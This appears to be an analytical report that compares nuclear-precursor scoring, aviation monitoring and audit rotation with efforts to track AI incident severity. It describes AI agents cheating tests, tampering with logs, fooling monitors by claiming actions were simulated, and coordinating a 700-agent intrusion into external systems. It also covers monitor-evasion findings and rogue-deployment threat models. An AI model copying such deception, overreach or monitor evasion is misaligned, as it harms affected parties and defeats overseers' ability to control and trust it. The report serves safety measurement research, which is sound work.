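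Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behavior before. Its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had described one model that justified fixing prices in a business simulation and another that recklessly searched for users' credentials. Even so, Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how serious the problem had become in Mythos 5.

Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release resembles the moving baseline at NASA. The company trained two versions, and the one trained without certain alignment exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more useful, its scores were generally comparable to those of an earlier model, and the difference was within normal variation. Like many of the shuttle decisions, the choice was defensible on the evidence at the time. Anthropic now calls leaving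 out the exercises a mistake and says it will not accept such a compromise as it trains more powerful models.

Habituation may have affected how Anthropic's staff handled warnings about training. Automated monitors flagged tasks that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say why. Its staff were creating tasks faster than the company could check them, so overload is at least as likely an explanation as habituation. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. NASA's precursor reviewers used such a criterion, requiring two types of evidence before they called a failure unlikely.

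Automated reviewers can also accept a reassuring explanation too easily. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the model's reasoning was removed. A reviewer, human or automated, should therefore probably look at what happened before reading why it was supposedly harmless.

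Anthropic deserves credit for investigating events that no victim had complained about and for correcting its own account within weeks. It says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture," which protected reporting depends on. It has also promised to publish findings about model behavior regularly, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Those criteria will matter most for minor events. In August, for example, Anthropic mentioned in passing that models had used several other configuration errors in its internal tests without compromising any outside system. It did not say how many there were or how close any had come to causing harm.

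## How do nuclear regulators tell whether near misses are getting worse?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, estimates how likely each near miss was to end in core damage, meaning overheating severe enough to damage the reactor's fuel. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program, which began in 1979, makes these estimates because a simple count can mislead when ten small faults matter less than one large one. The estimates put events on a common scale, so the NRC can compare events decades apart. But the program finds only about seven near misses, or precursors, a year, so it could easily miss a doubling of their rate over ten years. It also cannot score a problem that nobody has found, such as the corrosion that went undiscovered for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

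### From event report to score

In 1978 a review committee urged the NRC to analyze precursors with the methods engineers used to estimate the risk of a whole plant. According to *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024), one reason was doubt about whether the first such estimate had included every way an accident could unfold. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, and the NRC started its precursor program that summer.

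Plants must report failures of safety functions and departures from their licensed conditions. The NRC stations inspectors at every plant, and Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute." Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory screen the reports against a checklist that includes loss of grid power and failed emergency pumps. NRC analysts dismiss some of the remaining events after a simple calculation and run the others through a risk model of the plant. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Reviewers screened out 141, and analysts judged nine of the other 24 to be precursors. A tenth came from an inspection and involved a diesel generator failure that had not led to an event report.

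In the model, analysts treat whatever failed as certain to fail, and give everything that worked its usual chance of failing. A plant therefore gets no credit for a good outcome that depended on luck. This counters the tendency Dillon and Tinsley found to judge by outcomes.

*Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Lochbaum, 2015) illustrates the idea with a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks started the fire, which burned for more than six hours and disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment. Workers saved the core by improvising power connections to other pumps. The NRC later estimated that another fire that disabled as much equipment would have a 39% chance of causing core damage.

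The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the levels.

| Probability of core damage | NRC's term | An event at this level |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor | Loss of grid power at South Texas 1, 2024 (4 in 1,000,000) |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor | Electrical faults at Wolf Creek, 2012 (5 in 10,000) |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress | Loss of cooling water supply at Davis-Besse, 1985 (1 in 100) |

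### A worked example

Suppose a plant loses power from the grid. It has two backup diesel generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the crew will not restore power before the fuel overheats. Core damage requires all three failures, so its conditional probability, given the loss of grid power, is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/50,000

That is 20 in a million, which makes the event a precursor. If one generator had been out for maintenance, its chance of failing would have been 1, and the result would have been 1 in 1,000. The event would then have been a significant precursor, even if the other generator had started immediately and the lights had only flickered.

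Analysts use a second calculation when equipment was broken but wasn't needed during that time. Suppose a generator was broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, at a plant that loses grid power once every 50 years on average. The chance of losing grid power during those 73 days was 1 in 250. The broken generator would have raised the chance of core damage after a power loss from 0.00002 to 0.001. Multiplying that increase by 1/250 gives about 4 in a million, so this is a precursor too.

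The threshold varies by plant. When a reactor has actually shut down or lost power, the NRC raises the threshold above one in a million if a complete loss of normal cooling scores higher than that in the plant's model. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 scored 6 in a million, more than the South Texas event in the table, but the NRC did not count it because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

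### The yearly index and the trend test

The NRC tracks both the total risk from precursors and how often they occur. For the total, it calculates a yearly index by adding up the precursors' scores and dividing by the number of operating reactors. A fault that lasted several years counts in each year's index.

A few severe events account for most of the index. Nine precursors of 4 in a million each add up to 36 in a million, whereas one significant precursor adds at least 1,000 in a million. Between 2015 and 2024, two losses of grid power accounted for about 65% of the risk from all 74 precursors.

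For frequency, analysts following the NRC's *ASP Trend Analysis Guidance* fit the equation

ln(λ) = α + β*t*

where λ is the number of precursors per reactor per year and *t* is the year. If β is 0.08, the rate is growing by about 8% a year. The analysts then calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a slope at least this steep if the true rate were constant. They call a trend statistically significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

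The main test covers the latest ten years, so its starting point moves forward every year. The choice of period can change the result. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) found a statistically significant decline over ten years (p = 0.04) but no significant trend over twenty (p = 0.81).

Moving baselines like this one can hide slow growth. If precursors became 2% more common each year, their rate would more than double in 40 years, but it would rise only about 20% in any ten-year period, too little for the test to detect reliably. The NRC partly compensates by also testing twenty-year periods and, for the total number of precursors, the whole record since 1969.

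### What the record shows

Analysts found 169 precursors from 1969 through 1979 and used them to estimate that a reactor would suffer core damage about once every 430 years of operation. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was about once every 6,000 years. Sattison attributes the improvement partly to better equipment and added protection. But he warns against using the program's reports to judge long-term risk, because the NRC has repeatedly changed its models and its rules for selecting events.

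The number of precursors later fell sharply. The NRC counted 149 for 2008 through 2017 and 74 for 2015 through 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the program's history. Because the two periods share three years, 2008 through 2014 must have had about 75 more precursors than 2018 through 2024. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain that difference.

The number of event reports has fallen even faster, from 3,861 in 1981 to 370 in fiscal 2013 and 165 in 2024. Lochbaum explains that, at least until 2013, the number fell mostly because the NRC had stopped requiring reports of many minor events. As a result, the share of events that qualified as precursors rose from 0.42% for 1969 through 2005 to 3.7% in fiscal 2013. Someone who looked only at this share might think reactors had become much more dangerous.

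The NRC has also loosened one of its screening criteria. In 2017, an event qualified for further analysis if the plant itself estimated the risk at 1 in 100 million or higher. By 2024, the threshold for this criterion was 1 in a million. If plants estimate accurately, the NRC misses no precursors because of this change, but it is less likely to catch a plant that underestimates. Other criteria still send many events for analysis regardless of the plant's estimate.

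The most serious events provide stronger evidence of improvement. The NRC identified eight significant precursors between May 1985 and February 2002, and none since. For fiscal 2025, the NRC found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for its report to Congress on abnormal occurrences, a category that includes significant precursors. If significant precursors still occurred nearly once every two years, a gap of more than 23 years would be almost impossible. More detailed models may have lowered some scores, but probably not enough to explain the whole change.

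The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out on June 16, 2026. Comparisons between 2025 and earlier years need some care, because fewer inspections could lower the precursor count even if plants were no safer. Inspection findings accounted for about half of the precursors in the decade to 2024, and eight of the ten in 2024. The NRC (2026) rated its completion of 2025 baseline inspections red, its worst rating, and attributed this to the government shutdown. The problem could persist, because a 2025 executive order directs the NRC to revise its reactor oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens."

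### How much can ten events show?

The ten precursors in 2024 were more than the decade's average of 7.4, but this is weak evidence that anything got worse. If precursors occurred independently at a steady average of 7.4 a year, there would be ten or more in about one year in five. Even with an average of six, that many would occur in about one year in twelve. A low count is not very reassuring either. If the true average doubled from six to twelve, there would still be fewer than ten precursors in about one year in four.

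Real counts probably vary more than this, because precursors are not fully independent. In 2024, one failed generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted twice because it affected both reactors. South Texas had three precursors that year and only one in all the years before.

Even ten years of data can fail to reveal a large increase. With 74 precursors in total, the trend is statistically significant only if the fitted rate changes by at least about 8% a year. An increase of that size would double the rate between the first year and the last, but the test would detect a true increase that large only about half the time.

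The NRC nevertheless treats the absence of significant increases as a sign that plants are managing risk effectively and that its own oversight works. Its 2024 results fit that interpretation, but they would also fit a rise of several percent a year. The p-value for all precursors was 0.6, so the test found no clear evidence of change in either direction.

NRC staff pointed out a rise in emergency diesel generator failures even though the ten-year trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The failures produced 16 precursors between 2022 and 2024, tying the record for a three-year period, set from 1990 through 1992. The increase may be a coincidence, since anyone who checks enough kinds of equipment will eventually find a record. But plants depend on these generators when they lose grid power, as happened in both of the decade's most serious events. Engineers can look for a shared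 cause, such as poor maintenance, without waiting for more failures to make the trend significant.

### Has the program resisted habituation?

Several features of the program should make habituation less likely. Its basic thresholds have stayed the same for decades. It belongs to the NRC's research office, and in 1998 the commissioners told staff to keep this work independent of licensing, so the people who score an event are not the ones who approved the plant's operation.

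Analysts also score events for which no one was found at fault. A generator failure in 2023 affected both reactors at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The NRC found only a minor violation, which it could not directly connect to the failure. The analysts still classed the event as a precursor at both reactors, with scores of 10 and 5 in a million.

The NRC has reacted to a worsening trend at least once. In 2012 and 2013, its tests showed a significant increase in important precursors. Seven had occurred between 2010 and 2012, and six of them involved electrical distribution systems. In 2014 the staff began a detailed study of electrical failures, partly because of this increase. They planned to finish it in 2017, but the NRC moved resources to other work under an efficiency program and postponed completion until 2019.

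By then, the NRC had found no important precursors from 2013 through 2017, and the increase was no longer significant. The delay may have been a sensible use of limited staff, or several years without an important precursor may have made the unanswered question seem less urgent. In its published explanation, the NRC mentions only resources.

### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing cracked nozzles in the reactor vessel's head, the heavy steel lid over the core. They found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's highly pressurized water.

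Warning signs had accumulated for years. Workers had left boric acid deposits on the head after earlier refueling shutdowns, and rust had clogged the containment building's air filters so often that workers were changing them every few days. Staff had treated both as maintenance problems, much as NASA's managers treated foam damage.

The NRC had missed a chance to find the cavity sooner. In 2001, after similar cracks appeared at another plant, the NRC asked vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, but accepted the operator's offer to shut it down in mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later criticized the agency for appearing to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant.

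The precursor program could not have given the first warning, because it relies on plant staff and inspectors to recognize that something has failed. After they did, analysts estimated a 6 in 1,000 probability of core damage from the damaged head combined with two other faults found on different dates. One fault was that debris might have clogged the sump that collects water for emergency cooling, and the other was that pumps might have failed while recirculating that water. Reviewers who assessed each fault separately could have underestimated the danger.

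The NRC published a preliminary score in September 2004, about six months after Davis-Besse had restarted, which was too late to help decide whether the plant was safe to run. The score was more useful as a record. The 2017 annual report still described Davis-Besse as the last significant precursor, so staff who had joined the NRC since 2002 could see how bad an event had to be to reach that level.

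Davis-Besse was an extreme case, but degraded equipment often goes undiscovered for years. Of the 99 precursors from 2008 through 2017 that involved degraded equipment rather than a sudden event, 24% had existed for at least ten years. The yearly count therefore partly depends on when people discover problems, and it can stay low while undiscovered ones get worse.

### Accident paths missing from the model

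A model can score only the accident paths it contains. In the worked example, suppose contaminated fuel disables both generators in one of every 1,000 losses of grid power. Adding this path raises the probability of core damage from 20 to 70 in a million. Analysts who had not thought of contaminated fuel would get the lower figure and could not tell from the calculation that it was too low.

For 1990, NRC analysts identified 28 precursors, but they also listed 53 potentially significant events that they could not practically analyze or lacked enough information about. By 1997, no events fell into this second group, after the NRC had introduced more detailed models. However, Coyne reports that only 23 of the NRC's 67 plant models included fire in 2024. For the other plants, analysts have to estimate its effect from whatever fire studies are available.

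Real events can also reveal what a model is missing. Sattison suggests that if analysts cannot fit a notable event into a model, the model may be inadequate. This is a good reason to keep comparing models with experience, but the comparison can reveal a missing accident path only after part of it has occurred.

### Does the analysis come too late?

Lochbaum, who worked on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the program "about as useful as an appendix on a mannequin." He knew of no case in which it had changed the timing of a repair or revealed a problem that people had not already identified months or years earlier.

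The record partly supports him. The NRC did not finish analyzing the events of 1982 and 1983 until 1997. It has since become much faster. After two relief valves failed at South Texas in January 2024, the plant reported the event in April, and analysts completed a detailed study on July 1. But a fast analysis can miss something else that was broken at the same time. If a later report reveals it, the NRC does not redo the first analysis, although it considers the overlap if it analyzes the later event.

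Lochbaum's criticism is convincing if the program is meant to protect a particular plant, since inspectors and operators usually act long before a score arrives. It is weaker if the program is meant to judge whether events across the industry are getting worse, because that takes years of data anyway. A late score can still be useful for that, but only if someone acts on the trend. The delay to the electrical study is therefore more worrying than a score that arrives a few months after a repair.

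### Counting small deviations in aviation

Airlines can detect changes much faster because they have far more data. In a voluntary program called Flight Operational Quality Assurance, airlines analyze recordings from routine flights and flag flights that exceed preset limits, for example by approaching a runway too fast. Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights a year and 3% exceed some limit. Chance would usually change the expected total of 3,000 by less than 4%, so a 10% increase would stand out within a year. The recordings also capture deviations that the crew did not notice or would rather not report.

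An airline that counts fast approaches does not learn how close each one came to an accident. It cannot easily tell whether a rise in fast approaches outweighs a fall in hard landings, whereas the NRC can compare the risk from a broken pump with the risk from a fire. Large amounts of data do not guarantee a response either, as shown by the thousands of close encounters recorded before the 2025 collision near Washington. Outsiders also find it harder to check the airlines' conclusions than the NRC's, because airlines keep most flight data confidential. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a public database of every precursor since the program began, along with the final analyses.

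## Is anyone measuring whether AI anomalies are growing more severe?

Several groups count AI anomalies, but none yet publishes a measure that could reliably show whether the anomalies are growing more severe. No AI record has both the common scale and the long history of the NRC's precursor program. METR scores the severity of individual cases but doesn't track it over time. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tracks cases over time but mainly counts them. The large public databases depend heavily on what journalists report.

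Some evidence still suggests that severity rose in 2026. The best comes from OpenAI's review of a single training run, in which serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents rose sharply while the overall rate stayed roughly constant. No outsider has comparable data for other runs or other companies.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and scores each one for overreach and for deception. METR compiled the list for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and limits the user intended, for example by breaking out of a test environment. Deception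 covers what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user or erasing records.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each case within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

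A case can therefore score high even if it did no damage. This is a sensible way to grade near misses, since people tend to judge them by their outcome.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from their logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case "if applied." But OpenAI was not running its monitors on the evaluation that led to the July intrusion. Monitors can also fail. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, much as they can cover a model's written reasoning.

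The catalogue is a poor basis for measuring a trend because of how METR gathered the cases. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, where staff had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, and companies shared the last two anonymously. A company that published nothing would therefore look better than one that described its failures in detail. An Anthropic model also helped score the cases, including seven from its own system card. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

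METR says it adds cases as it finds them, but no additions appear to be public. The count was still 44 cases when The Decoder reported on it after the intrusion into Hugging Face. That intrusion, the largest known incident, therefore seems to have no score on METR's scale for such events.

### How much worse was the July intrusion?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, judged the July intrusion far more severe than any misaligned behavior publicly documented before. Cotra compared it with the typical case six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test to make it pass or looked at an answer file. In July, according to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The attack therefore involved nearly three orders of magnitude more agents than the typical earlier case.

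The number of agents involved is an imperfect measure of severity, though, because it partly reflects how many agents OpenAI was running. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says OpenAI gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents. A much smaller test could not have produced a group of 1,200, even if each agent had been just as willing to cheat.

The agents' behavior is better evidence of a change. They kept up joint projects for days, and some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others. They also tampered with activity logs, with partial success. None of METR's 44 earlier cases involved effective log tampering, so the July behavior probably also ranks higher on the deception scale. However, the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators.

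The comparison also depends on how much people knew about earlier events. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. It said those agents had carried out only "benign tasks." Agents had also used the German wiki in May and June. Including these cases makes the increase in July look less sudden, although the Hugging Face intrusion is still the most serious of the three.

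Misbehavior has also begun to interfere with measurement. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the intrusion, tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR could not confidently assess its abilities. This suggests that cheating had become frequent, but not necessarily that each case was more serious.

### Scheming-like behavior in public posts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked for trends in ordinary use instead of tests. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts in which users shared transcripts of their conversations with AI systems, usually as screenshots. They counted cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developer or user wants. They also counted related behavior that was only covert or only misaligned, such as ignoring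 a direct instruction.

The researchers' search terms produced 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. A cheap AI model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9. The researchers instructed it to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error if that explanation was at least as plausible. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot that looked more like scheming or a related behavior than a mundane mistake. After the researchers removed duplicates and experiments, 698 incidents with scores of 5 or higher remained.

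The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In a lower-scoring case, an agent pretended for seven hours to be a different, more capable model. Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, but some users permanently lost data.

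Credible incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. To check whether people were simply talking about AI more, the researchers compared this with two baselines. Posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI increased 1.3-fold. Credible incidents therefore roughly tripled as a share of posts that passed the first screening.

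This comparison adjusts for public attention but not for how much people used agents. Several new agent products came out during those months, and people may have given agents many more tasks without posting about AI much more often. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves growth of about 2.9 times, and a near tripling in the use of agents could account for all of it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no count of the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not, and that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise.

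The study provides even less evidence about severity. Its score combines the seriousness of the behavior with the quality of the evidence, so a clearer screenshot can raise it. About three-quarters of the incidents received the lowest qualifying score, so a slightly stricter grader would have excluded many of them. The same model scored every post, so a change of grader can't explain the increase. On a sample of 52 posts, the model's scores matched the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers' scores matched each other.

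The count has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that incidents nearly doubled from June to more than 300 in July and that deception worsened. But the study had already found 319 in the month to March 12. If the method has stayed the same, the count fell by about half by June and then returned to its earlier level, so it has not grown steadily. The Hugging Face intrusion also made headlines in July, which may have made users quicker to post about odd behavior.

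Eastern Eye (2026) puts the observatory's total for 2026 at more than 1,600. Most of the posts came from software developers, and the observatory believes it is missing many cases, because it can only find an incident if someone notices it, thinks it important and posts about it on X.

### The public databases

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 entries from May through July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1618, though some of the events took place years earlier. Only 11 of the new entries were in the group covering agents and cybersecurity. About 15 concerned manipulated media in Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports about an election there and worked backward through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure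 of how often harm occurs.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a much larger monitor that uses AI to classify news stories. In the second half of 2026 it listed about 18,712 incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where harm is only possible. The monitor classed job cuts at Barclays as an AI incident because the bank was using more AI. But the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* classes the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents as a hazard with no realized harm, although the summary on the same page says they led to security breaches. The label seems to depend on what a particular article emphasized. Using the number of incidents to track loss of control would therefore include the Barclays job cuts but miss these break-ins.

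Both databases are useful for finding examples but much less useful for tracking anomalies that do little harm, since journalists seldom write about those. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of reports depends on how often people use AI, how often it misbehaves, and how often people report the misbehavior. The figures below are invented.

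| Situation | Tasks given to agents | Incidents per million tasks | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Usage doubles | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| People also search harder | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Safer models, but usage doubles again | 40 million | 5 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

In the second row, reports have doubled although the agents are no more likely to misbehave. In the last row, reports have quadrupled from the start even though each task is half as risky. Incidents have still doubled, and the public bears the consequences. A government deciding how many investigators to hire should look at the total number of incidents, while a developer deciding whether its new model is safer needs the rate per task.

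Calculating a rate requires knowing how many opportunities there were for something to go wrong, and published totals of test runs can mislead. Anthropic found three incidents when it first searched 141,006 test runs, or about 0.002%. According to 80,000 Hours, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The second rate is nearly 4,000 times the first, but this does not mean the institute's agents were 4,000 times as dangerous. An agent can break into an outside system only if it has some route to the internet, and many of Anthropic's runs probably offered none. A fair comparison would count only the runs in which an agent had the opportunity.

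Delays in disclosure also distort the trend. Most of the incidents disclosed in the summer and fall of 2026 had happened earlier, so a chart by disclosure date would show a sudden burst beginning in July. Charting the same cases by event date would spread them back to January, but the most recent months would look too safe because nobody had found their incidents yet.

Incident categories also change. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a classification designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other." Updating the categories makes them useful again but prevents comparison with earlier years. There is also no agreed way to count repeats. If one flawed model deletes a thousand users' files, a database could record one incident or a thousand.

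Finally, the people who assign scores can get used to what they see. A rater who has just read about 700 agents attacking a company may give a low score to an agent that lies about running a test, though the same lie would have alarmed them a year earlier. Average severity scores could then stay flat while behavior got worse. Scores from AI graders can also shift if a newer model with different standards replaces the old one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. This kind of test can show where raters disagree at one time, but researchers would have to repeat it on the same incidents to detect changes in their scoring.

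### Proposed severity scales and escalation rules

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) proposed five warning levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. At Level 0, nobody has observed signs that people are losing control of AI. At Level 1, the signs come only from research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The institute rated the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as Level 2 in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

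The scale is simple enough for a government to use, but too coarse to track a trend. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer in a blog post in February 2026 would arguably have qualified as Level 2. If so, the later break-in by 700 agents did not raise the warning level.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried a set of rules instead of a single scale in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their eight criteria sort events into those that need an international response, those that warrant an alert, and those that officials can set aside. Some events, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model, lead to escalation even without confirmed harm. Another criterion assesses small cases with a shared cause together, because one fake sexual image may seem minor even when a chatbot is producing thousands an hour. A separate test determines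 whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that also affects other systems.

The researchers applied these criteria to ten cases, mostly real events. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The near-miss test worked for an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which had done little damage but could have done a great deal. But the rules set aside an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, even though the researchers label it a near miss. The severity scale also had no way of adding categories together. The fake images and psychological harm from chatbots both scored moderately high in several categories, but neither reached the "severe" level in any single one.

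For harms that never stop, such as psychological harm across millions of users, Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks monitor fraud losses in a similar way. Escalating on abnormal changes would avoid a permanent alarm, but it would catch slow growth only if the changes were measured against a fixed baseline.

### What an AI precursor index would need

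An index like the NRC's would need a severity scale that stays the same from year to year. METR's tiers are a reasonable start because they depend on what an agent did to evade oversight, not on how much damage resulted. But "routine monitoring" will mean something different in 2028 than it did in 2026, so the definition would have to name specific safeguards.

Raters would also need to re-score old cases alongside new ones without knowing which were which. Suppose the cases from 2026 originally averaged 4.0 on a nine-point scale. Two years later, raters score a mixture of cases from both years. The new cases average 4.0, but the old ones now average only 3.2, which means the raters' standards have shifted by 0.8. On the original scale, the new cases would average about 4.8.

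Keeping the raters blind would be difficult. Someone would have to remove dates and model names, and raters would still recognize famous incidents. An AI grader could help if the researchers kept using the same version. They would need a model they could run themselves, since companies retire old models.

Developers would have to supply the exposure data: how many tasks their agents performed, with what permissions, and how many of those tasks somebody checked. Anthropic's scan of about 481 million transcripts shows that a company can search at this scale. Such a total would be more useful if the company also reported how many of the transcripts gave an agent a chance to do serious harm.

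The hardest part is a model of how an incident could lead to catastrophe. A calculation like the NRC's might start with an agent that escapes its test environment. Suppose that monitors miss such an escape one time in five, that investigators then fail to find every copy of the agent one time in ten, and that an emergency shutdown fails one time in twenty. The chance that all three fail is

1/5 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

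If the company had left its monitors off, the first number would be 1 and the result would be 1 in 200. The second escape would score five times as high as the first, even if neither did any damage.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and multiplying them assumes that the safeguards fail independently. They may not, because an agent that has fooled the monitors may use the same access to interfere with the investigation. A rough model could still help to rank events, and the Frontier Risk Report provides part of one. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR's catalogue marks the incidents that came close to meeting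 the requirements for starting a rogue deployment.

AI researchers can also rerun a near miss, as Anthropic did with the model that had abandoned its attack. A developer could put each new model into the same recorded situations and count how often it goes further than earlier models did. This would measure change in the models without depending on what people choose to report, as long as the new models did not recognize the situations as tests.

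METR says it could periodically repeat the kind of assessment in its Frontier Risk Report. If it did so at the same four companies with similar access, and rescored the original 44 cases mixed in with the new ones, it could begin to distinguish changes in the agents from changes in the raters.

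## Does replacing reviewers keep them skeptical?

People who assess AI incidents for years can get used to them, and an obvious remedy is to replace the assessors periodically. Accountants have tried this for decades to keep auditors from growing too trusting of familiar clients. At large American companies, changing the partner who leads the audit has made little measurable difference on average. The strongest evidence on how to get honest reviews comes from an experiment in India that changed who chose, paid and checked the reviewers. Few organizations can review the most capable AI models, so regularly replacing one reviewing organization with another would be difficult, but each could rotate its own staff.

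An auditor who has approved a company's accounts for years may trust its managers, and may not want to find a mistake she missed earlier. A new auditor didn't approve those accounts, so she can take what accountants call a "fresh look." But she knows less about the business, so she may not recognize an unusual transaction, and managers can mislead her more easily.

### How long auditors may stay

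*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) traces the American rule to the 1970s, when the accounting profession adopted it after congressional investigations. The rule limits how long a partner can run a client's audit, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. Congress shortened the partners' terms in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The European Union (EU) also limits how long the firm can stay.

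| Rule | Who must leave | Longest term | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, before 2003 | Lead partner | 7 years | 2 years |
| US, since 2003 | Lead partner and reviewing partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| EU, since 2016 | Main partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU, since 2016 | Audit firm | 10 years, with extensions | 4 years |

An EU country may let an audit firm keep a client for 20 years if the client invites competing bids after the first ten, or for 24 if two firms audit the client jointly. With these extensions, a firm can keep a client for most of a partner's career.

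The United States considered firm rotation twice. In 2002 Congress asked its auditors at GAO to study it, and GAO concluded the next year that it might not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, reopened the question in 2011. Many companies and audit firms objected to the cost. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted to bar the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation, and the PCAOB dropped the idea soon afterward.

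### What happened when auditors changed

Gipper and colleagues used confidential PCAOB data on more than 17,900 yearly audits by six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The audits covered over 3,300 companies and included 3,852 changes of lead partner. They compared each company's audits early and late in a partner's term, using several signs of quality, such as whether the company later had to correct its accounts and whether inspectors found the audit deficient.

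On average, audits did not get worse as partners stayed longer, and they improved little when a new partner arrived. The one exception was that companies announced corrections to earlier accounts more often during a new partner's first two years, as one would expect if new partners find old mistakes.

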